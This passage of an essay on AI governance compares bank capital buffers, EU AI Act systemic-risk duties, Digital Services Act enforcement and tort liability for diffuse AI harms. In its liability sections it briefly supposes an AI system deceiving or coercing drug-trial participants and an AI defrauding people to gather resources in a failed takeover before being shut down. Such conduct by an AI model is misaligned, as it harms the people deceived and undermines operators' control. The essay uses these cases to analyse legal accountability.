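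Milieudefensie has also started a second case, which demands that Shell stop opening new oil and gas fields and cut its emissions in steps between 2030 and 2050. The first demand is for a conduct rule. Shell would know exactly what it had to stop doing, and a court could check whether it had stopped, even if nobody agreed on the percentage by which Shell should cut its emissions.

### A buffer for every bank

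Banking law uses a different method to turn a national figure into duties for companies. When lending grows much faster than the economy, a financial crisis becomes more likely. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) tells national authorities how to make banks hold extra capital in such periods. Capital is money from shareholders and retained profits, which can absorb losses before a bank fails to pay its depositors. When trouble comes, the authority can let banks use the extra capital so that they can keep lending.

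To get a starting figure, the authority divides total lending to households and businesses by GDP. It then subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio, and the difference is the credit gap, in percentage points. The guide is:

- if the gap is 2 or less, the buffer is 0%
- if the gap is between 2 and 10, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8
- if the gap is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5%

The percentages apply to a bank's risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans count for more. If lending is 126% of GDP and the trend is 120%, the gap is 6 percentage points, and the buffer is 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25%. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in that country, would need another $2.5 billion of capital.

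No single bank controls the national credit gap, but the duty isn't unfair in the way a duty to control unemployment would be, because the authority announces an increase up to 12 months ahead and each bank can calculate its requirement from its own accounts. The buffer applies equally to every bank that lends in the country, including banks that did nothing to cause the boom. The Committee justifies this by arguing that a careful bank can still suffer when the boom ends. Unlike a fine, the buffer also leaves the money in the bank.

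Foreign banks would have an advantage if the rule covered only domestic ones. Countries therefore apply one another's buffers, and a bank's overall rate is the average of those buffers, weighted by the share of its relevant lending in each country. A bank with 60% of that lending in a country with a 1.25% buffer and 40% in a country with none has a rate of 0.75%.

Evidence is mixed on whether the credit gap is a good guide. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends it as a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability across many countries and crises. *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Wezel, 2019) found that, in a sample of EU countries, the gap did not always work best for covering banks' loan losses.

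The ratio can also rise without any growth in lending. If GDP falls by 5% and lending stays the same, a ratio of 120% becomes about 126%. A country that was on trend would then have a gap of about 6 percentage points, and authorities who followed the formula would require its banks to build up more capital during a recession. The Basel Committee warns about this and tells authorities to use their judgement.

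National authorities appear to use a great deal of discretion. The European Central Bank (2019) reported that the credit-to-GDP gap was below 2 percentage points in all but two euro area countries, so the Basel guide gave most authorities no reason to impose a buffer. Döme and Sigmund found in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* that European authorities followed neither the guide nor the variables recommended by the EU's body for systemic risk. The legal duty on banks still works, because each bank has to hold whatever buffer the authority announces, but the link between the national indicator and that duty is much looser than the formula suggests.

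Many countries released their buffers during the Covid-19 crisis, the first time they had done so widely in a downturn. Governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were lending heavily, so it is hard to tell how much the buffers helped. The crisis did show that banks can use spare capital against a shock that the credit gap did not predict.

### Conditions for conversion

A regulator that wants to reach a target for society by limiting what companies do seems to need three things:

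- **A measurable indicator.** It has to track the outcome reasonably well, and officials must be able to update it often enough to act on it. Tons of sulphur were easier to measure than the health of lakes, but the cap was useful only because sulphur was damaging the lakes.
- **Known sources.** The regulator has to know whose conduct affects the indicator and have power over enough of them. The limits on factories cannot clean the river if most of the phosphorus comes from farms that need no permit.
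- **A defensible way to divide the burden.** Fuel use in past years provided one for sulphur dioxide. The judges in The Hague could not find one for Shell.

The bank buffer requires less information because it mainly prepares banks for a crisis instead of trying to prevent one. The authority only has to know which banks a crisis would hurt, not which ones caused the boom, and it can divide the burden according to how much each has lent.

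The table applies the three conditions to some outcomes that AI might affect.

| Outcome | Measurable indicator? | Known sources? | Defensible division? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by AI data centres | Yes, from meters | Yes | Yes, by tradeable shares |
| Wrong decisions on loans | Partly, by reviewing samples | Yes, the lenders | Yes, by number of decisions |
| Concentration of the AI market | Yes, within a defined market | Yes, the developers | Disputed |
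| Jobs lost to AI | Total employment only | Only in part | No |
| Health of democratic institutions | Only fragments | No | No |

Electricity use would be the easiest to cap, but it is not the main worry about AI. A government could also cap the total computing power used to train models, because large training runs need many specialised chips in a few big data centres. But regulators would not know how much harm that computing power causes, as if they had capped sulphur emissions without knowing how much sulphur reaches the lakes. The cap might also miss small but capable models such as o1-mini.

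The main problem with a society-wide target for market concentration is dividing it into limits for individual developers. A rule that no developer may hold more than 18% of the market would keep the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index at or below 1,800, but it would force a developer with a better product to turn customers away. Many people would see that as punishing success.

With employment, the difficulty comes earlier, because nobody can reliably separate the jobs lost to AI from those lost for other reasons. A rule modelled on the bank buffer could avoid the question of cause. For example, AI companies might pay into a fund for unemployed workers only when unemployment was more than 1 percentage point above its long-term average, with the rate rising linearly from zero to 2% of revenue at 3 points above. Each company could calculate its payment, but it would also pay during a recession that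 AI had not caused. The levy would also be a tax with an automatic trigger, because companies would give up the money, whereas a bank keeps its buffer.

Democratic institutions fail all three conditions, which limits how far Smuha's analogy with environmental law can go.

The buffer may be a better template for addressing society's dependence on a few AI systems. Suppose 80 of a country's 100 hospitals come to rely on the same model for sorting emergency patients. A fault in it would affect all 80 at once, even though each hospital might have chosen sensibly. A health ministry could count how many hospitals use each model and, once more than half relied on one, require those hospitals to keep a tested alternative and run it for a day each month. No hospital would have to control what the others bought, and an inspector could check whether each had a working backup. The ministry would have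 to set the threshold by judgement, as banking authorities mostly do, and hospitals would have to report which models they use, including any hidden inside other companies' software.

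## How EU law turns society-wide risk into duties on companies

In the hospital example, a ministry measures how far society depends on one model and then tells each hospital what to do. EU law on the most advanced AI models leaves most of that work to the companies that build them. Each developer looks for the risks its own model poses to society, decides how much risk is acceptable, and justifies the decision to a regulator.

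### What the AI Act requires

Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from a model's developer to the businesses that build products on it.

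The phrase about society could cover almost everything that worries people about AI, but the other conditions narrow it considerably.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) point out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the Commission could designate R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that falls below the threshold on the company's own figures.

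Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The developer must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". This last requirement comes closest to a duty about the state of society, but the Act doesn't specify how far a developer has to reduce a risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that it is unclear from the Act what assessing and mitigating would mean in practice.

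Independent experts finished a voluntary code in July 2025. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a developer can carry out its Article 55 duties. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

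### From a list of risks to a decision

Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the Code goes through these steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that might be systemic. It starts from five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It also draws on a list of examples, including concentration of power, economic security and democratic processes.
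2. It examines the nature of each risk and what might cause it. The three conditions from Article 3(65) are essential. Other characteristics only strengthen the case, such as harm that arrives quickly or is hard to reverse.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic risks of this particular model, and adds four that every developer must always include.
4. It analyses each of these risks by writing scenarios, gathering information, testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
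5. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin.
6. It goes ahead if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The four fixed risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Manipulation could undermine democratic processes, so every developer has to consider at least one way a model could cause society-wide harm. That harm begins with a model manipulating the people it talks to, which a developer can test for in advance.

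The developer sends its results and its reasons for going ahead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The whole process is an elaborate management-based rule. It is stricter than a duty only to plan, because a developer may not proceed with a model whose risks it has found unacceptable, although the developer itself defines which risks are acceptable.

### Where concentration of power can drop out

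Suppose most large employers and government ministries in the EU come to rely on one company's model, and the company is preparing the next version. Concentration of power is one of the Code's examples, so the company has to consider it when compiling its list of risks.

The risk may not survive the next step, because it has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read that requirement:

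- On the narrowest reading, only the most advanced models may pose that kind of risk at all. This would exclude nearly everything, since older models can also assist a cyberattack or make biased decisions.
- On the middle reading, the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater than older models do.
- On the broadest reading, the risk only has to come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models can do it too.

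Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the middle one best fits the Act, the Code and the Commission's guidelines. Under the middle reading, whether a risk is specific to a new model depends on how much the model increases that risk compared with older models. Suppose an older model raises a terrorist group's chance of building a biological weapon from 1% to 2%, and a new one raises it from 1% to 10%. The risk is then specific to the new model. If both models wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants from a minority, discrimination is not specific to the new one, however many employers use it.

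The developer in the example could argue that ministries depend on its model because of long contracts and the cost of switching. It could add that a two-year-old model with the same contracts would have created the same dependence, so the concentration of power does not result from advanced capabilities. On the middle reading, this is a good argument, and it would remove the risk from the assessment however great the dependence.

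A regulator would have a better case if the concentration of power came from the model's abilities. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. A developer whose best model speeds up its research might pull further ahead of its rivals with every version, which an older model could not have made possible. The Code therefore covers power from a technical lead better than power from a large market share.

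The other essential conditions are also hard to apply. A dominant AI company clearly affects the EU market, but it is less clear that a government does so when it uses AI to replace officials who might have refused an unlawful order. Hacker and colleagues argue for reading "market" broadly, so that fundamental rights count as part of the legal structure that makes the EU market what it is. They concede that the wording doesn't settle the matter. A developer could also argue that only its product spreads down the value chain, while the power stays with the developer.

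If the risk remains under consideration, the developer has to estimate it. Testing a model before release cannot show how many ministries will be unable to manage without it in five years, but the Code also allows market analysis, forecasts and expert panels. The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". For the four fixed risks, the developer has to define measurable risk levels based on the model's capabilities. For concentration of power, it may use another criterion if such levels are unsuitable. For example, it might accept the risk as long as one rival sells a comparable model.

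The Code's examples of safeguards would not help much either. Filtering training data or teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does not reduce dependence on the model. Limiting access to approved users could make the problem worse, because the developer would decide which companies and governments got its most powerful model.

The AI Office has ways to get a developer to reconsider a risk it has dropped. The developer must describe how it looked for risks of all five broad types and take into account relevant information that the Office sends it. If the Office published figures on how many ministries rely on each model, every developer that had signed the Code would have to consider them. The Office could challenge a poor reason for dropping the risk much more easily than it could show that a given level of dependence was too high, since neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on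 dependence.

### How the list changed

About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the list of compulsory risks shrank during the process.

| Version | Risks every developer must treat as systemic | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Developers may identify more |
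| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers must consider a further list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | An optional list, which now includes discrimination |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider the five broad types and keep the risks they judge systemic |

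The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) accommodated slow, diffuse harm better than the later versions. It described risks by several attributes, including their speed, which could be gradual or sudden, and the actor behind them, which could be "none". The second draft made speed a reason for calling a risk systemic, and the final Code keeps "high velocity" as a characteristic that counts towards that classification. A gradual risk lacks this characteristic but can still qualify.

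The second draft, which the European Commission released that December, also introduced a practical test of whether a risk is "assessable at the level of model providers". This is very close to the conduct view's condition that a company must be able to find out what a duty requires. In the same draft, the risks for developers to consider included single points of failure that arise when a whole system relies on a few models, as in the hospital example. The final list of examples covers critical infrastructure but doesn't mention that kind of reliance. It includes concentration of power, which the first two drafts left out. Employment is missing from all the lists, unless a developer counts it under "economic security".

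The change that caused most controversy came in March 2025, when discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights became optional. A developer had to think about these risks only where they were reasonably foreseeable, and assess them further only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters accepted that the risks were serious, but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", in the words that CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes. (CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.)

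CDT answered them law by law:

- The rest of the AI Act mostly regulates AI systems, the finished products, and not the models inside them. A product may contain a very powerful model and still fall outside the high-risk categories. Even for a high-risk product, the provider only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's own design or through information for users.
- The EU's data protection law applies to AI models case by case, and regulators are still working out how.
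- The Digital Services Act covers very large platforms and search engines, so it reaches a model only if one of them uses it.
- The Digital Markets Act covers companies that the Commission has named as gatekeepers. Not every leading AI developer is one, and the act contains no duty to assess effects on fundamental rights.

CDT's most convincing point is that developers can fix faults that the companies using their models can't. A recruiter can count the applicants its software rejects, but it can't retrain a model that someone else built. The third draft also required developers to tell their business customers very little about the training data. If a model favours some dialects over others, thousands of recruiters may end up with the same fault, and only the developer can correct it at the source. CDT also cites research in which larger models were better at understanding African-American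 English but more prejudiced against it. Such bias might count as specific to advanced models even on the drafters' reading.

CDT's claim that the draft removed all incentives for developers to deal with such risks goes too far, because employers still have to obey discrimination law and some would avoid a model that exposed them to lawsuits. But an employer has much less reason to care whether its supplier is accumulating power. The law that comes closest to addressing that problem, the Digital Markets Act, regulates how gatekeepers run particular services.

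Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues suspect another motive. They report that a participant in a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing the burden on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Their view is not an independent second opinion, because one of the three helped write the AI Act and another works for CDT.

The final Code partly addressed the critics' concerns, because it requires every developer to look for risks to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues still see a large gap, since discrimination is not among the four fixed risks and it is uncertain whether developers or the AI Office will address it in practice.

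### The older law on platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, also uses the term "systemic risk", but it bases its heaviest duties on the size of a service. These duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess four groups of risks at least once a year: the spread of illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on civic debate, elections and public security; and effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how the design of their services contributes to these risks, including the algorithms that recommend content. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

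Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act. One of their main reasons is that a platform can't drop elections from its DSA assessment by showing that an older or simpler platform would have had the same effect on them. Another is that the DSA doesn't require an effect on the EU market. They also describe a "moving target problem" in the AI Act. If better models appear, last year's model may no longer count as one of the most advanced, even though just as many people use it and it can do just as much harm. A platform, by contrast, remains under the DSA as long as it has enough users.

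Their argument is persuasive for discrimination and elections, but it doesn't apply to every society-wide outcome. The DSA's four groups of risks include neither employment nor the concentration of economic power, so the AI Code at least names something the DSA omits. The DSA also has no general definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who worry that this leaves political pressure and bargaining between platforms and regulators to determine the term's meaning. These scholars also worry that experts from different disciplines could reasonably reach incompatible conclusions about the same platform's risks.

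The AI Act and the DSA both apply when a platform builds a general-purpose model into its service. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that manages its risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this presumption can work only if the platform assesses the model and the service together. Their example is Grok, xAI's model, which produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people on X. The model made the images and the platform spread them, so a company that assessed each separately could underestimate the risks of both. In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok.

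### What the platforms published and what the Commission enforced

Platforms must publish their risk assessments, with confidential information removed, and a report from an independent auditor they pay. The first large batch appeared in November 2024. Many platforms rated each risk before safeguards, listed the safeguards, and then rated the remaining risk. Each company chose its own method, so the same level of risk to elections may be rated "medium" by one platform and "low" by another.

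An early analysis of these reports by civil society groups, which CDT mentions, found that platforms had concentrated on risks created by their users and neglected risks from the design of their own services, including their algorithms. The groups campaign for stricter rules, but if they are right, the finding is serious because the drafters of the AI Code relied on the DSA to deal with some of the risks they made optional.

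An auditor gives a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion on whether the platform complied with each duty. It can check that the company considered the platform's effect on elections, consulted suitable experts and introduced the measures it promised. The law sets no limit on that effect, so the auditor can't check whether the platform stayed within one.

In one early case, the duty to assess risks did lead a company to withdraw a feature available to millions of people. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had launched the reward scheme in France and Spain without first assessing its risks, such as addiction. TikTok withdrew the scheme, and in August the Commission made TikTok's commitment not to bring it back in the EU legally binding, without finding that the company had broken the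 law.

Other cases took longer. In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products. Temu had relied on general industry information, while the Commission's test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe toys and small electronics. In February 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view about addictive features of TikTok's main app, such as endless scrolling.

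At that point the European Commission had not issued a final decision that any company had breached Article 34 or 35. Its first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Each of these broke a more specific rule, and breaches of more specific rules are easier to prove.

The Temu case shows that a duty to assess risk is enforceable when the regulator can check the assessment. The Commission could buy toys, test them and compare the results with what the company had written. Election risks are far harder to check. After Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, the Commission opened a case about TikTok's handling of election risks. It has to show that TikTok failed to assess the danger properly or to take suitable measures,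 but not that TikTok changed the result, which might be impossible to prove. The case therefore concerns the company's conduct, even though the worry is the election.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to ensure that models already on the market in August 2025 comply. The proceedings that led to X's fine took almost two years. At that pace, an AI Act case opened in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028.

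### Documents or results?

The second draft of the Code proposed performance indicators to measure success, such as the percentage of commitments for which a developer had written down its procedures, with a target of 100%. A developer could reach many of these targets without making anyone safer. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and made the reporting duties more precise instead.

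Reports can still be useful because the AI Office receives them from all developers, while each developer sees mainly its own model. Suppose four developers each judge society's dependence on their model acceptable because customers could switch to one of the other three. If all four run their models in the same company's data centres, one failure could stop them all. Hacker and colleagues describe a related danger, in which models trained on similar data make the same mistakes at the same time. The Office could discover either problem by comparing the reports and then warn every developer, but the Act sets no target that would require it to keep acting until the danger fell.

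Some of the data needed to judge these duties should already exist, because developers must compare a model's risks with and without safeguards and describe how they decided to go ahead. The AI Office could publish yearly totals, without naming companies, of how many assessments led a developer to delay a model, restrict it or add a safeguard. If 40 assessments in a row ended with an unchanged release, that could mean that the assessments were a formality, or that developers had fixed the problems earlier because they knew an assessment was coming. The Office would have to look at developers' earlier test results and internal decisions to tell which.

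Platforms could produce stronger evidence with experiments. Suppose a platform with 60 million users changes its recommendation algorithm before an election, starting with a random half of them. If 1.5 million people in the unchanged half see a false claim about the date of the vote, and only 600,000 in the other half do, researchers can conclude that the change cut exposure from 5% to 2%. They still won't know whether the claim caused anyone to miss the vote.

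No developer could run such an experiment on concentration of power, because there is only one EU market to observe. The simplest useful figure would be the number of developers whose reports identify concentration of power as a systemic risk. If none did while ministries and employers came to rely on fewer models, the duty to assess would have failed at the third step, before anyone had to decide how to respond. If several did, the AI Office could check whether they had changed anything as a result, for instance by making it easier for customers to move to a rival. A later fall in concentration would be weaker evidence of the law's effect, since cheap models from new competitors could have caused it instead.

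## Whether liability can reach diffuse harm

EU law requires developers to assess risks before anyone is harmed. Liability applies afterwards, when a victim sues for compensation. Most such claims fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, from car accidents to faulty products. The prospect of paying compensation should also make companies more careful beforehand, without a regulator telling them how.

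Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be the main way to control frontier AI. But even he accepts that tort law cannot handle political disinformation or election interference. The difficulty is what a claimant has to prove.

### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the most widely available tort claim. It has four elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
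- **Breach.** The defendant failed to take reasonable care.
- **Causation.** The claimant would not have suffered the harm without that failure, and the link between them is not too remote.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a kind of loss for which courts award compensation.

A negligence claim requires proof of duty, breach, causation and harm. A pedestrian hit by a texting driver can usually prove all four. An office clerk whose employer replaces her with an AI system would probably fail to prove that the system's developer owed her a duty. Courts generally don't require a business to protect strangers from purely financial losses, and a company that sells a better product owes nothing to its competitors' workers.

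A claim about concentration of power would fail on the element of breach. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil explains that courts examine breach narrowly. After a road accident, they consider whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have been enough. A claimant would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer neglected, but winning most of the market with a good model is not careless, however much power the developer gains.

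A liability claim over the erosion of public trust fails most clearly on the requirement to prove damage. Suppose fake videos become so common that people stop believing genuine news footage. Everyone is worse off, but no viewer has an injury or a financial loss to show a court. A politician could sue over a fake video that defamed her, but her claim would be for the harm to her own reputation, not for the public's loss of trust.

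Causation would be a problem for all three claims even if courts relaxed the other elements. In the earlier unemployment example, AI caused one of the seven percentage points. The chance that AI put a randomly chosen unemployed person out of work would therefore be one in seven, or about 14%, while civil courts normally require a probability above 50%. These problems add to the ones Smuha identified, such as losses too small to justify a lawsuit.

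### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Weil wants to change tort law mainly to deal with catastrophes. His first change would make developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had taken reasonable care. The law already holds people strictly liable for blasting with dynamite or keeping tigers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that a developer can follow every established safety practice and still release a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe.

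Strict liability doesn't help if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible. Weil tells Filan that insurance policies tend to cap coverage at around $10 billion. A company loses no additional money for harm beyond what it and its insurer can pay.

His solution is to make the developer pay earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the claimant's loss, to cover the risk of the larger disaster.

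Suppose a developer releases a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 million. The same fault also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a smaller "warning" harm, after which the developer can be sued. If the court then awarded $10 million, the developer would expect, at the time of release, to pay only a thousandth of that, or $10,000. For the expected payment to match the risk, the award has to be $10 billion:

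award = size of the catastrophe × chance of the catastrophe ÷ chance of the warning harm

That is about as much as insurers will cover. If the warning harm had only a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil makes the same point with ratios. If there are 1,000 warnings for each catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, but with only 10 warnings, the limit falls to 10 times the maximum.

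Weil's main example leaves out the last step in calculating punitive damages, which is to divide the expected loss from a catastrophe by the probability of the harm that led to the award. In the example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into taking part. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. Weil supposes that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is right only if the harm to the participants was certain. If it had a one-in-ten chance, the total award would have to be $20 billion.

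A more general formula appears in his post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

S is the claimant's share of the punitive damages, and N is the expected harm too large to compensate. C_P is the claimant's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. E_P measures how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halved the risk of this injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

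In the $10 trillion case, suppose the warning harm is a single $10 million injury and E_P equals E_A. C_T is then a thousandth of $10 million, or $10,000, and the formula gives the required $10 billion. But the post also describes estimating C_T as working out how much harm the system has actually done. That would make C_T $10 million and reduce the award to $10 million. A legislature that adopted the formula would have to decide which value of C_T juries should use, because the two awards differ by a factor of 1,000.

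### Why gradual change escapes

A court can award punitive damages only in a successful lawsuit. The trial participants can sue because the system deceived them and they fell ill. But if AI gradually eliminates most paid work, the smaller harms along the way are individual job losses, and the people who suffer them have no claim. A larger number of job losses doesn't help, since none of them gives a court a case in which to award punitive damages for the rest.

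Some routes to concentrated power have precursors that liability can reach. Weil mentions a failed takeover in which an AI system defrauds people to build up resources before its operators shut it down. The victims could sue, and a jury could take account of what the system might have done next. If a company gained the same power through sales, there would be no fraud victims to sue.

Competition between developers also breaks the chain of causation. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI feels pressure to hurry, and OpenAI's next system injures someone. He thinks the victim could plausibly sue OpenAI but not Meta. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this kind of structural risk. Governments are even harder to reach, because they are generally immune from lawsuits and their officials care more about politics than damages. Weil therefore advises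 against relying on liability to stop governments from abusing AI.

### Objections to the proposal

Existing law is the most immediate obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove against a developer that followed normal practice. The US Supreme Court has also said that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and Weil's trial participants would receive 200 times theirs. He replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter, and that this doesn't depend on malice. But economists made a similar argument decades ago and courts did not adopt it, so he tells Filan that legislation is more likely to succeed. A statute would also give developers advance notice, which might satisfy the constitutional concern.

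A jury would have to estimate the tiny probability of something that has never happened. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk rests on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. He also thinks random errors would do little harm, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This reply works if some juries guess too high and others too low, but not if all the expert witnesses rely on the same mistaken theory and there are no past catastrophes to check it against.

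Developers might also prevent the injuries that serve as warnings without removing the underlying danger. A company could train its model never to lie to patients without changing whatever made it willing to deceive people. Weil accepts this in a discussion below his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says that courts should give heavy weight to how closely each injury is related to the catastrophe. He concedes that the scheme would work badly if developers expected few warnings. In that case, governments might need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

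Some developers may not believe that their models are dangerous. Weil would require them to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more capable models, so that a more cautious insurer would have to agree before each release. Insurers would be as short of evidence as juries, but they would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk.

Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects that liability accounts for harms but not benefits. A developer whose model tutors a million children well gets no credit for that when one person sues. Weil answers that customers already pay developers for most benefits, and that governments can subsidise the benefits that reach everyone else.

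### Liability by market share

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued several makers of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. She alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took the drug while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills.

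The California Supreme Court let her proceed if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills. On a $1 million judgment, a company with 30% of the market would owe $300,000.

Dividing liability by market share could stop each of the five developers in the unemployment example from blaming the other four, but it can't divide responsibility between AI and a recession. Sindell knew which product she was suing over and had a recognised injury, and lacked only the name of the manufacturer. A random unemployed person doesn't know whether AI had anything to do with his dismissal.

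The DES makers also sold essentially the same drug, so market share was a fair measure of the danger each had created. AI models differ in how they behave and how carefully developers have tested them, so market share would be a poor measure of the danger from each. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in 2001, partly because guns are not interchangeable the way DES pills were.

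### Public nuisance

A public nuisance claim does not require an individual victim. The claimant is usually a government, which alleges that the defendant has unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the whole public. Traditional examples are blocking a road and polluting a river. A court can order the defendant to stop the interference or to pay to remedy it, which lawyers call abatement.

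Lawsuits over opioids had mixed results. In 2019 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million to help address Oklahoma's opioid crisis. The state's supreme court overturned the order in 2021, holding that nuisance law didn't extend to making, marketing and selling lawful products. It noted that the company had sold only about 3% of the state's prescription opioids and could not control how people used them afterwards. Yet that same year a New York jury found the drugmaker Teva liable for a public nuisance, and Johnson & Johnson and three distributors agreed to a national settlement worth up to $26 billion. In 2024 Ohio's supreme court ruled that a state statute barred nuisance claims over the sale of products, which undermined a judgment of about $650 million against three pharmacy chains. Defendants have therefore paid far more under the threat of such lawsuits than the legal doctrine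 alone would suggest.

Social media is a closer comparison with AI. Leicht uses teenage mental health to show what product rules miss. He argues that if phones and social media did harm a generation, the cause was their combined spread, not any single release.

Two American cases from 2026 tested how far liability could reach. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley sued Meta and YouTube for negligence, saying that their platforms had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, but she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm (Hindustan Times, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). In March the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube (CBS News, *Meta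 and YouTube found liable on all charges*).

The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). If the verdict survives appeal, it will show that a jury can divide responsibility for a harm with many causes. But it compensates only one person for her illness, and other teenagers would each need to bring their own case.

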